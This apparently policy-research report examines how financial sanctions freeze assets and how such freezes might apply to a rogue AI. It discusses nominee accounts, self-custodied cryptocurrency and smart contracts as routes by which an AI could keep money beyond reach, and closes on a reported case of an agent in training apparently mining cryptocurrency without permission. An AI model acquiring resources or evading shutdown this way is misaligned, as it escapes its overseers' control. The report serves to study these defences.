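OFAC's 50 Percent Rule extends a freeze to unlisted companies that are at least half owned by listed persons. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) applies the rule to combined stakes and to ownership through chains of companies. If one listed person owns 30 percent of a company and another owns 25 percent, their combined stake is 55 percent, so the freeze covers the company.

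The rule can also reach far down a chain of ownership. If a listed person owns 60 percent of company A, A is blocked. If A owns half of company B, B is blocked too, even though the listed person's share of B is only 30 percent.

But this rule is based on ownership, not control. It does not cover a company just because a listed person owns 49 percent of it and makes all its decisions. OFAC advises caution in such cases because it may add the company to the list later. Until it does, the company can generally keep using its bank account, provided the listed person takes no part in the transactions.

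The EU uses both tests. Its ownership threshold is also 50 percent or more, though until July 2024 it was "more than 50 percent," according to Akin Gump's *EU Publishes New Best Practices Guidance, including Updated Ownership Test* (2024). A company counts as controlled if, for example, a listed person can appoint most of its board, use its assets or dominate its decisions in practice through a front company. The company can try to prove otherwise. The Council's warning signs include a sale of shares just before the owner was listed, a suspiciously low price, a buyer who is a relative or former employee of the owner, and a listed person making decisions for the people supposedly in charge.

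That last sign fits a rogue AI better than anything in the American ownership rule. An AI could run a company through a hired director without owning any shares, so a test based on share ownership would miss it. Under the EU's control test, officials would at least look at who makes the decisions. The test would still be hard to apply, because a company register may name the director and shareholders but does not record who instructs the director. It would also work only if the law allowed governments to list the AI, or someone in its place.

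### Why a ban on transactions has the same effect

OFAC's *Directive 4 (as Amended) under Executive Order 14024* is worded more narrowly than a full freeze. It bans transactions with Russia's central bank but permits all other dealings with the bank's property unless another rule forbids them. The EU's original ban was similar. Asked whether the central bank's assets were frozen, the European Commission avoided the word "frozen" and replied that the EU prohibits transactions related to managing them.

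For money already in an account, the difference hardly matters, because the custodian has to refuse the central bank's instructions under either measure.

The two measures differ more for payments passing through a bank. If a foreign bank sends dollars through New York for someone on the main list, the New York bank must block the payment and keep the money. If the target is under a narrower ban such as Directive 4, the New York bank would normally reject the payment and leave the money abroad. American banks also report the two kinds of property separately. OFAC's *Guidance on Filing the 2026 Annual Report of Blocked Property* (2026) tells them to leave assets immobilised under Directive 4 out of their lists of blocked property.

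Directive 4 also treats subsidiaries differently, because the 50 Percent Rule does not apply to it, as OFAC's *Does the 50 Percent Rule apply to Directive 4* (2022) confirms. Banks instead have to look for companies acting as intermediaries. Kelley Drye's *General Licenses & FAQs Clarify the Scope of Russian Central Bank Sanctions* quotes OFAC's warning that the central bank might use import or export companies to trade currency on its behalf. One sign would be currency trades that did not fit a company's activity over the previous 12 months.

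The assets also stay immobilised when they change form. The New Lines Institute's *Resolving Accountability Over Russian State Assets* (2025) gives the example of a Canadian government bond that Russia's central bank held through Euroclear. When the bond matures, Canada pays the money into Euroclear's account at a Canadian bank. Euroclear then has a claim on the Canadian bank, and Russia's central bank has a claim on Euroclear for the same amount. In normal times, Russia's central bank would tell Euroclear within moments to reinvest the cash or pay it out. Since 2022 Euroclear has had to ignore those instructions, so the cash stays in its account at the Canadian bank.

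The Canadian bank's records list Euroclear as its customer and probably do not show that the money is connected to Russia. The freeze still works because Euroclear knows about the connection. One custodian in a chain can be enough to stop the money if it knows the owner and obeys the order. Since December 2025 the Council of the European Union has also required holders to manage this cash separately, which should make it easier to trace.

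### Freezing money that nobody had counted

The EU froze the reserves without knowing how much it had frozen, and took 15 months to find out. In May 2022 Didier Reynders, the EU's justice commissioner, gave the first official figure, saying governments had reported about €23 billion of central bank assets (Euronews, *Brussels says about $24 billion of Russian central bank assets frozen*, 2022). On that count, the EU held less than a tenth of the $300 billion frozen worldwide. He did not explain why the figure was so low and would not say whether every government had reported.

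In February 2023 the EU adopted its tenth package of Russia sanctions, which required firms holding immobilised central bank assets to report them to national authorities and to the Commission. The first reports were due by 12 May, according to Interfax's *Russian Central Bank assets frozen in EU more than 200 bln euros*. On 15 May, Reynders (2023) told the European Parliament in *Answer given by Mr Reynders on behalf of the European Commission* that the amount was "not yet known". He did have a figure of €20.95 billion for the frozen assets of listed people and companies, which firms had to report under a different regulation.

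Ten days later the Commission announced that the EU had immobilised more than €200 billion (Bloomberg Law, *EU Blocks More Than €200 Billion in Russian Central Bank Assets*, 2023), more than eight times the first count. The increase was not new money. *Answer given by High Representative/Vice-President Kallas on behalf of the European Commission* (2025) confirmed that the central bank's assets at EU depositories had been immobilised since February 2022. The first count was probably so low because governments could pass on only what firms had told them.

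Other governments were also slow to count Russia's frozen reserves. OFAC added a reporting duty to Directive 4 in May 2023, and Britain introduced one that December. The New Lines Institute compared published figures with the reserves Russia had declared in Western currencies at the end of 2021, and could not account for between $72 billion and $93 billion. Russia may have moved some of this money before the invasion, or governments may hold some of it without having disclosed it.

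A government therefore does not have to find the money itself if every custodian knows the owner's name. The EU could give one order to thousands of firms, and each could look up Russia's central bank in its own records. Euroclear, for example, could identify the Russian reserves it held without the Commission's help.

Until the reports came in, the Commission could not easily tell a bank that held no Russian reserves from one that was ignoring the order. The method also depends entirely on the name on the account, so if a rogue AI spread its money across a hundred nominees, every bank in Europe could obey an order against the AI and still freeze nothing.

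### Estimating the share a freeze would catch

A simple formula brings these conditions together. It is worked out here and does not come from a sanctions authority or a published study:

**Share frozen = the sum, over all holdings, of w × r × b × m × s**

For each holding:

- **w** is its share of the target's total wealth.
- **r** is 1 if a participating state can reach it and 0 if none can.
- **b** is 1 if a custodian can block it and 0 if there is no such custodian.
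- **m** is the chance that someone matches it to the owner in time to act.
- **s** is the share of the holding that the owner has not yet moved when the block takes effect.

The terms multiply, so if any of them is zero, the freeze catches none of that holding. For Russia, reach was the main limit. About half of its reserves were in countries that took part, and the other terms were close to 1 for that half, so the freeze caught about half of the total.

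Suppose a rogue AI has $10 million. It keeps $6 million in a nominee company's bank account in a participating country and $4 million in cryptocurrency in self-custody. Investigators have an even chance of linking the company to the AI, and a fifth of the money in the account is gone by the time the bank acts. To favor the government, assume investigators are certain to trace the cryptocurrency before any of it moves.

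| Holding | w | r | b | m | s | Share of total wealth frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominee's bank account | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 24% |
| Cryptocurrency in self-custody | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | | | | **24%** |

The freeze catches 24 percent, or $2.4 million, on average. With only one bank account, it would catch either $4.8 million or nothing, depending on whether investigators linked the account to the AI.

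These numbers are invented, but they illustrate where extra effort would help most. If investigators were certain to identify the company, the expected share would double to 48 percent. If the bank instead acted before any money left, the share would rise only to 30 percent. Even with both improvements, it could not exceed 60 percent, because no custodian can block the cryptocurrency.

A government may have to choose between gathering stronger evidence and acting sooner. Suppose investigators spend another month on the case and raise the chance of a match from 50 to 90 percent, but the AI moves more money in that month and leaves only 30 percent of the original balance. The expected share frozen then falls from 24 percent to about 16 percent, so the government would have done better to act on the weaker evidence.

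## How much of a target's wealth past freezes have caught

The 2022 freeze caught about half of the Russian central bank's reserves, even though the bank had spent eight years preparing for sanctions. Freezes on a few other states caught a larger share. Targets who hide their property have probably lost a much smaller share, but nobody knows how much they owned, so any comparison is rough.

### What Russia lost and what it kept

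At the start of 2022, Russia held its reserves in nine currencies and gold. Reuters gives dollar values for the currencies of countries that joined the freeze. The gold and yuan figures below are calculated from percentages that the Bank of Russia (2022) published.

| Holding, start of 2022 | $ billion | Share | Within the coalition's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euros | 207 | 34% | Yes |
| US dollars | 67 | 11% | Yes |
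| Sterling | 37 | 6% | Yes |
| Yen | 36 | 6% | Yes |
| Canadian, Australian and Singapore dollars, Swiss francs | 28 | 5% | Yes |
| Gold | 132 | 22% | No, stored in Russia |
| Yuan | 105 | 17% | No, held in China |
| **Total** | **612** | **100%** | |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding.)

Other sources give larger totals. The Bank of Russia's headline figure for the end of 2021 is $630.6 billion, and Interfax's *Central Bank to stop disclosing data about reserve structure* (2022) gives $643.2 billion for 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion.

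The gap between $612 billion and $630.6 billion probably comes mostly from the accounting for special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that the International Monetary Fund creates for its members. Russia received $17.5 billion of SDRs in August 2021, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia’s reserves ended 2021 at an all-time high of $630.5bn* (2022). A country that receives SDRs takes on an equal obligation to the fund. The headline figure of $630.6 billion includes the SDRs in full. The Bank of Russia (2022), in a separate report on its assets, counts only Russia's net position with the fund, which the new SDRs would hardly have changed.

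The choice of total makes little difference to the share frozen, since $300 billion is 49 percent of $612 billion and 47 percent of $643 billion. The uncertainty about how much the coalition froze matters more. The New Lines Institute could trace $269.7 billion with confidence, while Russia's central bank has put the sum at $300 billion to $350 billion, according to Reuters. Those figures imply a share between 44 and 57 percent of $612 billion. Some of the confusion comes from mixing currencies. Caprile and colleagues put the amount frozen worldwide at nearly €300 billion, or roughly $330 billion at the early 2022 exchange rate.

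The formula for the share frozen multiplies reach, blocking, matching and speed for each holding, and it helps to account for the reserves that the freeze missed. The coalition's currencies made up 61 percent of the reserves, or $375 billion. If every term had been 1 for those holdings, the freeze would have caught all of them. It caught about $300 billion, or four-fifths of that amount.

Besides early withdrawals and undisclosed holdings, the missing $75 billion may include money the freeze could never have reached, because a currency can be held outside the country that issues it. The New Lines Institute notes that Russia reported $57 billion of assets in Japan but only $36 billion in yen. The other $21 billion may have been in dollars. Japan joined the freeze, so it probably froze this money, but a dollar deposit in a Chinese bank would not have been frozen.

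The freeze caught none of Russia's gold or yuan. No foreign government could have frozen gold in a Moscow vault. China could have frozen the yuan but did not take part. If it had, the freeze could have caught about two-thirds of Russia's reserves.

Russia also kept its SDRs, about $25 billion according to Exante Data's *Historical Freeze of Russia's Central Bank Reserves*. They were of little use because a country has to exchange SDRs for currency with another IMF member before it can spend them, and most of the members with useful currencies had just joined the sanctions.

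### Eight years of preparation

Russia had been moving its money out of reach since 2014. From the end of 2013 to the end of 2021, the Bank of Russia cut the dollar's share of its assets from 41.6 to 10.9 percent. It raised gold's share from 8.3 to 21.5 percent and the yuan's from zero to 17.1 percent, so the two together grew from about 8 percent of its assets to 39 percent.

Russia might have kept more of its reserves out of the freeze if it had not bought so many euros. In 2021, the dollar's share of its reserves fell from 21.2 to 10.9 percent while the euro's rose from 29.2 to 33.9 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Russia Added Yuan, Euro to Reserves Before War, Cut Dollar Share*. Moving from dollars to euros would have been sensible protection against US sanctions alone, but it gave no protection once the EU joined in.

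Russia's central bank said it kept dollars and euros because supporting the rouble requires the currencies in which Russia trades and in which Russian companies and banks have borrowed. Gold and yuan were safer from sanctions but less useful for this purpose. A rogue AI could face a similar choice between money that is hard to freeze and money that is easy to spend.

The gold has since risen in value, reaching $402 billion by 1 February 2026, according to TASS's *Russia’s international reserves up 10.43% in January 2026* (2026). That is about $270 billion more than at the start of 2022, an increase nearly as large as the amount the coalition froze. Total reserves had reached $834 billion. This figure includes the frozen assets, which Russia still counts in its published reserves. Those reserves stood at $606 billion on 1 April 2022, five weeks after the freeze, according to BOFIT's *No growth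 this year for Russia’s foreign reserves* (2022). The frozen assets are closer to a third of the 2026 total than a half.

### Freezes on other central banks

Only two earlier freezes in the last century were larger than Russia's as a share of all countries' reserves. Ferrari Minesso and colleagues put Russia's frozen assets at about 2.5 percent of world reserves. The American freeze on Iran in 1979 covered almost 4 percent, and the freeze on French gold in the Second World War almost 5 percent. Most of the dates and sums that follow also come from their case histories.

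On 4 November 1979, demonstrators overran the US embassy in Tehran and took dozens of hostages. President Jimmy Carter froze Iran's assets ten days later, hours after Iran's acting foreign minister announced that the country would withdraw its money from American banks.

The order and related measures deprived Iran of more than $12 billion in deposits, gold and other property. Over $5 billion of this was outside the United States, mostly as dollar deposits. The freeze caught these dollar deposits because banks had to clear dollar payments through New York. It also covered deposits in other currencies at foreign branches of American banks, but the US government released those when other governments objected.

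Iran sued to recover its dollar deposits abroad. In January 1981, before the courts had settled the matter, it released the hostages in exchange for part of the money. Ferrari Minesso and colleagues think that Britain might not have let an American order freeze billions of dollars in London indefinitely. A later case supports their view. When the United States froze about $1 billion of Libyan assets in 1986, a Libyan state bank sued two American banks in London for its deposits. The Libyan bank won, and the US Treasury allowed the American banks to pay.

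**Iraq and Kuwait, 1990.** Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August, and President George H. W. Bush froze the assets of both governments the same day. The order against Iraq caught about $1.9 billion in the United States. Four days later the UN Security Council imposed financial sanctions that applied worldwide.

Bush froze Kuwait's money so that Iraq, which had occupied the country, could not take it. The United States never disclosed the sum. Kuwait's central bank had reserves of $3.1 billion at the end of 1989, but the Kuwait Investment Authority, a state fund, managed most of the country's foreign wealth. A similar order might be useful against a rogue AI that had taken over a company's accounts. The government could freeze the money in the company's name without proving that the AI owned anything.

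President Barack Obama froze Libyan government assets on 25 February 2011, about ten days after the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began. The UN called on all its members to do the same on 17 March. The freezes blocked an estimated $100 billion abroad, about $30 billion of it under American jurisdiction.

The UN released the Libyan central bank's assets in December 2011 but kept the Libyan Investment Authority, the state's investment fund, under a freeze. Banks in Belgium, including Euroclear, held about €16 billion for the fund. Belgian officials interpreted the EU's rules as covering the assets but not the interest and dividends they earned, so the banks paid those out for several years. In 2018 a UN panel of experts concluded that the payments had broken the freeze. The payments did not reduce the original sum, but they gave the target a steady income from frozen property.

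**Afghanistan, 2021.** The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021 but could not get at the Afghan central bank's money in New York, even though President Joe Biden did not sign an order blocking it until 11 February 2022. Under a 1941 US law, the secretary of state decides who represents a foreign government in its dealings with American banks. The United States did not recognise the Taliban, so American banks had no reason to follow the Taliban's instructions.

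Biden's order covered about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves. Ajmal Ahmady, who ran the bank until the Taliban takeover, put its total reserves at about $9 billion, so more than three-quarters was in the United States. Half of the $7 billion later went to a fund in Switzerland for the benefit of the Afghan people. The other half stayed frozen while American victims of terrorism tried to claim it in court.

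### Two freezes that caught most of the money

The cases above seldom come with a reliable figure for the target's total wealth. Two others do.

In November 1965 the white minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence from Britain. Three weeks later Britain appointed new directors to the Reserve Bank of Rhodesia and took control of its assets in London, which were worth $25 million, about half of the bank's foreign reserves. Another third was in South Africa. Although South Africa was friendly to the Rhodesian government, its central bank froze these reserves because it could not tell which set of directors represented the Reserve Bank. Britain and South Africa together blocked about five-sixths of the reserves, and Switzerland also froze the part it held.

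The second case is Iran in 2018, when President Donald Trump withdrew from an international agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and restored American sanctions. Because other parties to the agreement opposed this, the United States relied on secondary sanctions, which threaten to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they deal with the target. By the IMF's measure, which counts only reserves that a country can readily use, Iran's reserves fell from $122 billion in 2018 to $15 billion in 2019, meaning it had lost access to about 88 percent of them.

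Part of the drop could be money Iran spent that year. Even so, a single government seems to have made a larger share unusable than the whole coalition did in Russia's case.

### Owners who hide their property

In June 2022 the REPO task force, which the G7, Australia and the European Commission use to trace Russian assets, said its members had blocked more than $30 billion belonging to sanctioned Russians. By March 2023 the total had risen to more than $58 billion.

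Most of this was probably in Europe. *Using Frozen Russian Assets to Rebuild Ukraine* (Kaca 2023) reports that EU governments had frozen €21.5 billion by May 2023. The EU's list then named 1,473 people and 206 companies and other bodies, so the average was about €13 million each. That is very little for a list that included Russia's two largest banks and dozens of oligarchs, although many of the soldiers and officials on it may have owned nothing in Europe. Britain reported £22.7 billion frozen by October 2023, according to figures cited by the New Lines Institute.

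Kaca blames the shortage of specialist investigators and the poor state of European company registers. Companies have to report who owns them, but the entries are often too vague to show whether a sanctioned person owns the company.

Owners can also change what the records show. A trust held the companies of Andrey Melnichenko, a Russian coal and fertiliser billionaire, for his benefit. He gave up his position as beneficiary on 8 March 2022, the day before the EU listed him, and his wife took his place. The EU did not list her until June.

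Sometimes the records are in order but nobody connects them to the target. OFAC listed Suleiman Kerimov, another Russian billionaire, in April 2018, but did not identify and block Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust with more than $1 billion of assets in which it said he had an interest, until June 2022. The assets were in the United States, and American companies could have blocked them at any time. OFAC was lucky that so much money was still there after four years. In the formula, reach and blocking were both 1 during that time, but matching was zero.

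### Al-Qaeda

The United States had tried to freeze al-Qaeda's money before the attacks of September 2001, but an August 1998 order against Osama bin Laden caught very little. In July 1999 President Bill Clinton also froze the assets of the Taliban, to put pressure on them for sheltering bin Laden. That order caught about $217 million in gold and cash, because the Afghan central bank kept it in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

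President George W. Bush signed a much broader order on 23 September 2001, twelve days after the attacks. Governments found the easiest assets first. UN monitors reported in 2002 that governments had frozen about $112 million worldwide in the first three months and only about $10 million in the next eight.

It is hard to say how much of the $122 million belonged to al-Qaeda. The staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, cited a CIA estimate that the group spent about $30 million a year. If the whole sum had been al-Qaeda's, governments would have frozen about four years of its spending, which would surely have crippled it. Much of the money must have belonged to other people on the lists. For example, in November 2001 the United States froze the funds of American offices of al-Barakaat, a Somali money transfer network, and released some of the funds the following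 year for lack of evidence.

The Commission thought freezes had accomplished little. It complained that international procedures now included waiting periods, so governments lost the element of surprise and would almost certainly freeze little money. Targets could also use simple methods to get around a freeze within weeks.

### Visible and hidden owners compared

The table lists the main cases, along with the 1998 freeze on Yugoslavia, which is important for judging how much warning matters. "Time" runs from the event that prompted the freeze to the legal order, unless otherwise noted.

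| Target | Owner | Sum frozen | Estimated share of wealth | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodesia, 1965 | On record | $42 million | About five-sixths of reserves | 22 days in Britain |
| Iran, 1979 | On record | Over $12 billion | No reliable total | 10 days |
| Iraq, 1990 | On record | $1.9 billion in the US | No reliable total | Same day |
| Kuwait, 1990 | On record | Not published | No reliable total | Same day |
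| Yugoslavia, 1998 | On record | Little | Low | 40 days after a public threat |
| Libya, 2011 | On record | About $100 billion | No reliable total | About 10 days in the US |
| Iran, 2018 | On record | About $107 billion out of use | About 88% of reserves | Six months' notice |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | On record | $7 billion | Over three-quarters of reserves | Six months, but no access meanwhile |
| Russia's central bank, 2022 | On record | About $300 billion | About half of reserves | 4 days |
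| Sanctioned Russians, 2022 | Often hidden | Over $58 billion by March 2023 | Unknown, probably low | Days to years |
| Al-Qaeda, 2001 | Hidden | At most $122 million in 11 months | Unknown, probably low | 12 days |

The obvious explanation is that a freeze catches more when custodians know who the owner is. The two Russian rows are the best evidence for this. In both cases, largely the same governments gave orders to the same banks in the same period. They tied up half of the central bank's reserves within days but were still finding individuals' property a year later. However, the hidden owners also differed in other ways, so something else might account for the result.

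**Size.** Big fortunes don't seem to be easier to freeze just because they are big. The largest sums in the table belonged to visible owners, but Rhodesia's central bank had only about $50 million abroad and still lost access to most of it. Size does matter indirectly, because a central bank with $600 billion has few places to put it other than the government bonds and large banks of rich countries, while an owner with $10 million has far more choice. A rogue AI might therefore become easier to freeze as it grew richer, though by then it would also have had longer to prepare.

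**The number of governments taking part** mattered a great deal for Russia, which could otherwise have moved its money from dollars into euros. But it does not explain why the same coalition did worse against individuals, or why the United States did so well on its own against Iran in 2018. Which governments take part seems to matter more. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain froze about $1.5 billion of Argentine assets. It left out the overseas branches of British banks to avoid a dispute over jurisdiction, and no ally froze anything. Britain could not threaten foreign banks as the United States later did, because those banks could do without sterling far more easily than without dollars.

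**Warning** is the most serious rival explanation, because two governments with money in their own names escaped freezes once they had warning. In December 1991 the European Community threatened Libya with sanctions over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya reportedly moved its liquid assets from elsewhere in Europe to Switzerland and the Gulf, and the UN did not vote for a freeze until November 1993. In April 1998 a group of Western governments announced a freeze on Yugoslavia's assets over its conduct in Kosovo. The EU took 40 days to put the freeze into law, and by then Yugoslavia had moved its accounts.

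A known owner can fail to move its money out of reach even when it has time to act. Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and within days tried to move about $1 billion of the central bank's money out of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. American officials stalled the transfer until Biden signed an order that gave them the legal authority to block it. They could do this because they knew whose account it was and who had just taken over the country. A similar request from an unknown company would probably have gone through. Iran had six months of notice in 2018 but did not benefit much from it, since most large banks were unwilling to risk their American business by accepting its money.

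Past freezes suggest that freezing a large share of someone's wealth nearly always requires knowing who owns it, but that this is not enough. Yugoslavia's assets were fully visible, but the order came too late to catch them.

Hidden owners may also lose less of their wealth to freezes for reasons that have little to do with hiding. Al-Qaeda used couriers, cash and informal money dealers, so some of its wealth had no custodian who could be ordered to freeze it, even if the owner had been identified. Only two of the eleven cases in the table involve hidden owners, which is too few to separate these effects properly.

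### The missing totals

The share of a target's wealth that a freeze catches depends on the target's total wealth, which for hidden owners is mostly guesswork. The 9/11 Commission's staff found that bin Laden had received about $1 million a year from his family until 1994 and that donors paid for almost all of al-Qaeda's activities. Before 2001, many people believed that he had inherited about $300 million. If governments had frozen $5 million of al-Qaeda's money, that would have been less than 2 percent of the supposed fortune but about a sixth of the group's spending in one year.

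Underestimating a target's total wealth can also make a freeze look too successful. Officials usually freeze hidden property as soon as they find it, so if they count only the property they know about, they will seem to have caught nearly all of it. Central banks publish accounts and rich lists estimate oligarchs' fortunes, but investigators would have no equivalent source for a rogue AI. They might know how much it had stolen from a particular exchange, but they would have little idea what it had earned elsewhere or already spent.

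## What an AI's money could consist of, and who could stop it

Investigators might never learn how much money a rogue AI had, but they could work out what kinds of assets it probably held. For most kinds, a bank, an exchange or some other firm could refuse to pay out. The main exception is cryptocurrency in self-custody, though its owner often still needs a firm's help to spend it. Identifying which assets belonged to the AI would be a bigger obstacle, because the records would probably show somebody else's name or no name at all.

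### Bank accounts in someone else's name

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes banks as a "chokepoint" for ordinary money, because people generally have to hold and send it through a bank. American "Know Your Customer" rules strengthen banks' control by requiring them to identify their customers.

If a nominee held the account for an AI, the bank's customer records would be complete but would identify the nominee instead of the AI. The bank could block the account within minutes of learning about the AI, but finding out could take years, as it did with the Delaware trust linked to Suleiman Kerimov.

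Relying on a nominee is also risky for the AI. The nominee could keep the money, and an AI could hardly sue to get it back. The police can also question or arrest a nominee, who may then cooperate. A government might therefore reach the AI's money through the people who worked for it, even without knowing where the AI was running.

### Accounts that belong to real customers

An AI could also use someone else's account. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an October report for the news site Axios, described AI agents operating inside customers' accounts at major American banks. Usually the customer had agreed to this and given the agent their login details, although most banks require people to log in themselves. In other cases, agents contacted call centres or seemed to do things the customer had not asked for.

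These reports are weak evidence that any agent has gone rogue. The sources are anonymous and describe no thefts. An agent that phones a bank may just be following a broad instruction, such as to sort out someone's bills. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Mills said in an interview for CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that many of the cases were just customers giving a password to an agent the bank had not vetted.

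Officials should worry more that many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to distinguish an authorised agent from one that had broken in.

If a rogue AI got into a customer's account, the bank would not need a sanctions order to stop it. The money would still belong to the customer, so the bank could cut off the login and give the customer a new one. But the bank would have to notice the break-in before the AI sent the money somewhere else. Some banks are already planning how to secure accounts and restore access after an attack.

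Banks are also trying to keep agents out. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking agents supplied by other companies, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Most banks allow or plan to allow "read-only" access, which lets an agent see a balance but not make payments. Bank executives expect customers to want more. If banks allow more, an unauthorised agent will be harder to spot among the agents that customers have authorised.

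### Balances at cryptocurrency exchanges

A cryptocurrency exchange trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money or other cryptocurrency. Many exchanges also hold their customers' coins, which lets them refuse a withdrawal within minutes. If an exchange checks its customers' identities, it also has a name on file.

Marino and Juels consider exchanges one of the few places where governments can still exert control over cryptocurrency. Firms that store customers' secret keys are another, so regulators concentrate their identity checks on both kinds of business. But the checks vary widely in quality, and some exchanges operate from countries that barely regulate them. In the formula for the share frozen, a balance at one of those exchanges might score zero for reach, even though the exchange could easily block it.

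The exchange may also have less time to act than a bank would, because cryptocurrency markets never close.

### Stablecoins

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep it worth a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. Owners can hold stablecoins with their own key, like any other cryptocurrency, but the issuer may have built in a way to block them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that two large issuers, Circle and Tether, freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests.

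An issuer can block an address, the string of characters that identifies a wallet on the network, without knowing the owner's name. Investigators would still have to show that the address belonged to the AI, but they would not have to find a nominee or search a company register.

Stablecoins are also a likely choice for an AI that wants to buy things. Allen and colleagues describe new payment systems that let software agents pay websites automatically. These systems overwhelmingly use stablecoins because their price hardly moves. Like Russia's dollars and euros, stablecoins would be easier to spend than the alternatives but also easier to freeze.

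Marino and Juels are less confident in this control, because stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them. As more sellers accept stablecoins directly, owners will also have less need to use an exchange, which is one of the places where they might be identified.

### Cryptocurrency in self-custody

Marino and Juels mainly argue that cryptocurrency can remove the control point that banks provide. A blockchain is a record of transactions copied across many computers. A payment goes through if the sender signs it with the right secret key. To stop it, someone would need control of most of those computers, which is very hard to get. Nobody can reverse the payment afterwards.

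On a public blockchain, anyone can see the balance and every payment, but they are listed under an address instead of a name. A bank knows its customer's name, but outsiders can't see the money in the account. Investigators might therefore watch a rogue AI's fortune grow on a blockchain without being able to freeze or seize it, or even knowing that an AI owned it.

Marino and Juels illustrate the danger with an agent whose operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which is a blockchain program that can hold money and pay it out automatically. Usually nobody can delete or change such a program. If the agent itself ran on a network that no single company controlled, it might be impossible to identify or switch off.

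A smart contract could also keep paying out an AI's money after the AI had been shut down. An AI could put money into a contract that automatically pays anyone who completes a certain task. Because the payment is automatic, the people doing the work would not have to trust the AI or know what it was. Officials would have to stop the money from reaching anyone who could use it, as well as shut down the AI.

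Marino and Juels acknowledge several weak points in this argument. The public record helps investigators trace payments. Owners often have to deal with an exchange eventually. The users of Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, have reversed transactions at least once. Some people also say these are familiar cryptocurrency problems with a new kind of user. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate on a much larger scale than people and may pursue goals nobody gave them.

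North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts show that human thieves can already build up a fortune without a bank, which makes the money hard to freeze. A government can sometimes seize such money by finding the secret key that controls it. An AI has to store its key somewhere, and investigators who found the right machine could use the key to move the coins themselves, unless another copy of the AI had moved them first.

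AI agents with human operators already control some money in this form. Marino and Juels mention an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into handing over cryptocurrency worth $100,000. A third, Terminal of Truths, promoted a joke cryptocurrency it held until its holding was worth more than $1 million. None of these agents was rogue, and the sums are small compared with those in past freezes.

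Developers could limit what such agents can spend. Marino and Juels suggest spending caps, wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's, and human approval for payments that look unusual. Allen and colleagues add "circuit breakers", which would suspend an agent that suddenly began spending much faster than normal. These measures could work well for an agent whose developer gave it a wallet, but an agent that learned to create its own wallet would not have any of them.

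### Computing credit, hardware and goods

An AI might also convert its money into prepaid computing credit, which is a balance that a customer has paid to a cloud company in advance. Only that company can honour the credit. It has an account name and a payment record for the customer, and it can cancel the credit at once. If the AI is running on the company's machines, the company can also stop the program. Credit is therefore the easiest asset on this list to block, provided the company knows which customer's credit to cancel.

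Hardware is harder to deal with because no central record-keeper could cancel it. An AI could own chips, servers or robots through a nominee, and a freeze order would leave them running. To stop them, officials would need the police, a court, the landlord or the data centre that houses them.

Seizing servers might take days or weeks, but moving a room full of them is slow too. Someone has to sign for the delivery, rent the space and pay for the electricity, so more people witness a move of physical goods than a transfer of coins. An owner is therefore less likely to get hardware out of reach in time than a bank balance.

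### The forms compared

The table gives this report's rough estimates of how soon each block could take effect. Time is measured from when investigators have connected the asset to the AI, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Form | Who could block it | Identity on record | How soon a block could take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominee's bank account | The bank | The nominee's | Minutes after the bank gets the name |
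| Real customer's bank account | The bank or the customer | The customer's | Minutes after someone notices |
| Balance at an exchange | The exchange | A customer's name, if the exchange checks | Minutes, if the exchange cooperates |
| Stablecoins | The issuer | An address, often with no name | Soon after the issuer agrees |
| Cryptocurrency in self-custody | Nobody, until it reaches a firm | An address, often with no name | When the owner tries to use a cooperating firm |
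| Prepaid computing credit | The cloud company | The account holder's | Minutes |
| Hardware and goods | Police, courts, landlords or data centres | The buyer's or tenant's | Days to weeks |

Someone could block six of the seven forms directly, but none of the records would name the AI. Records did name Russia's central bank as the owner of its reserves, and the main limit on the 2022 freeze was which assets governments could reach.

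The form in which an AI held its money could greatly affect how much a freeze caught. In the earlier invented example, the AI had $6 million in a nominee's bank account and $4 million in self-custody, and a freeze would catch 24 percent of the total on average. If the $4 million were in stablecoins whose issuer would obey the order, and investigators traced all of it before any moved, the expected share would rise to 64 percent. If investigators had only an even chance of tracing the stablecoins, and half were gone by the time the issuer acted, the expected share would be 34 percent.

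### Control over the servers

It may be possible to shut down an AI even when nobody can block its money. Companies that sell wallets for AI agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, because the agent can then earn and spend money and so "survive" by itself. Allen and colleagues call this a misconception. In their view, a wallet automates payments, so the agent can trade without asking a person to approve each step. It does not make the agent more intelligent or harder to shut down, since whoever runs the servers can still turn them off.

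They add that an agent does not need a blockchain to pay for things automatically, because ordinary financial systems can do the same. Juels is one of the editors of their survey, which comes from a research group called the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3). The survey therefore qualifies Marino and Juels's warning more than it contradicts it.

This kind of control ended the best-known case of an AI agent trying to generate cryptocurrency without permission. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the training of an agent called ROME. During the training, a firewall at Alibaba's cloud service reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations that are rewarded with new coins.

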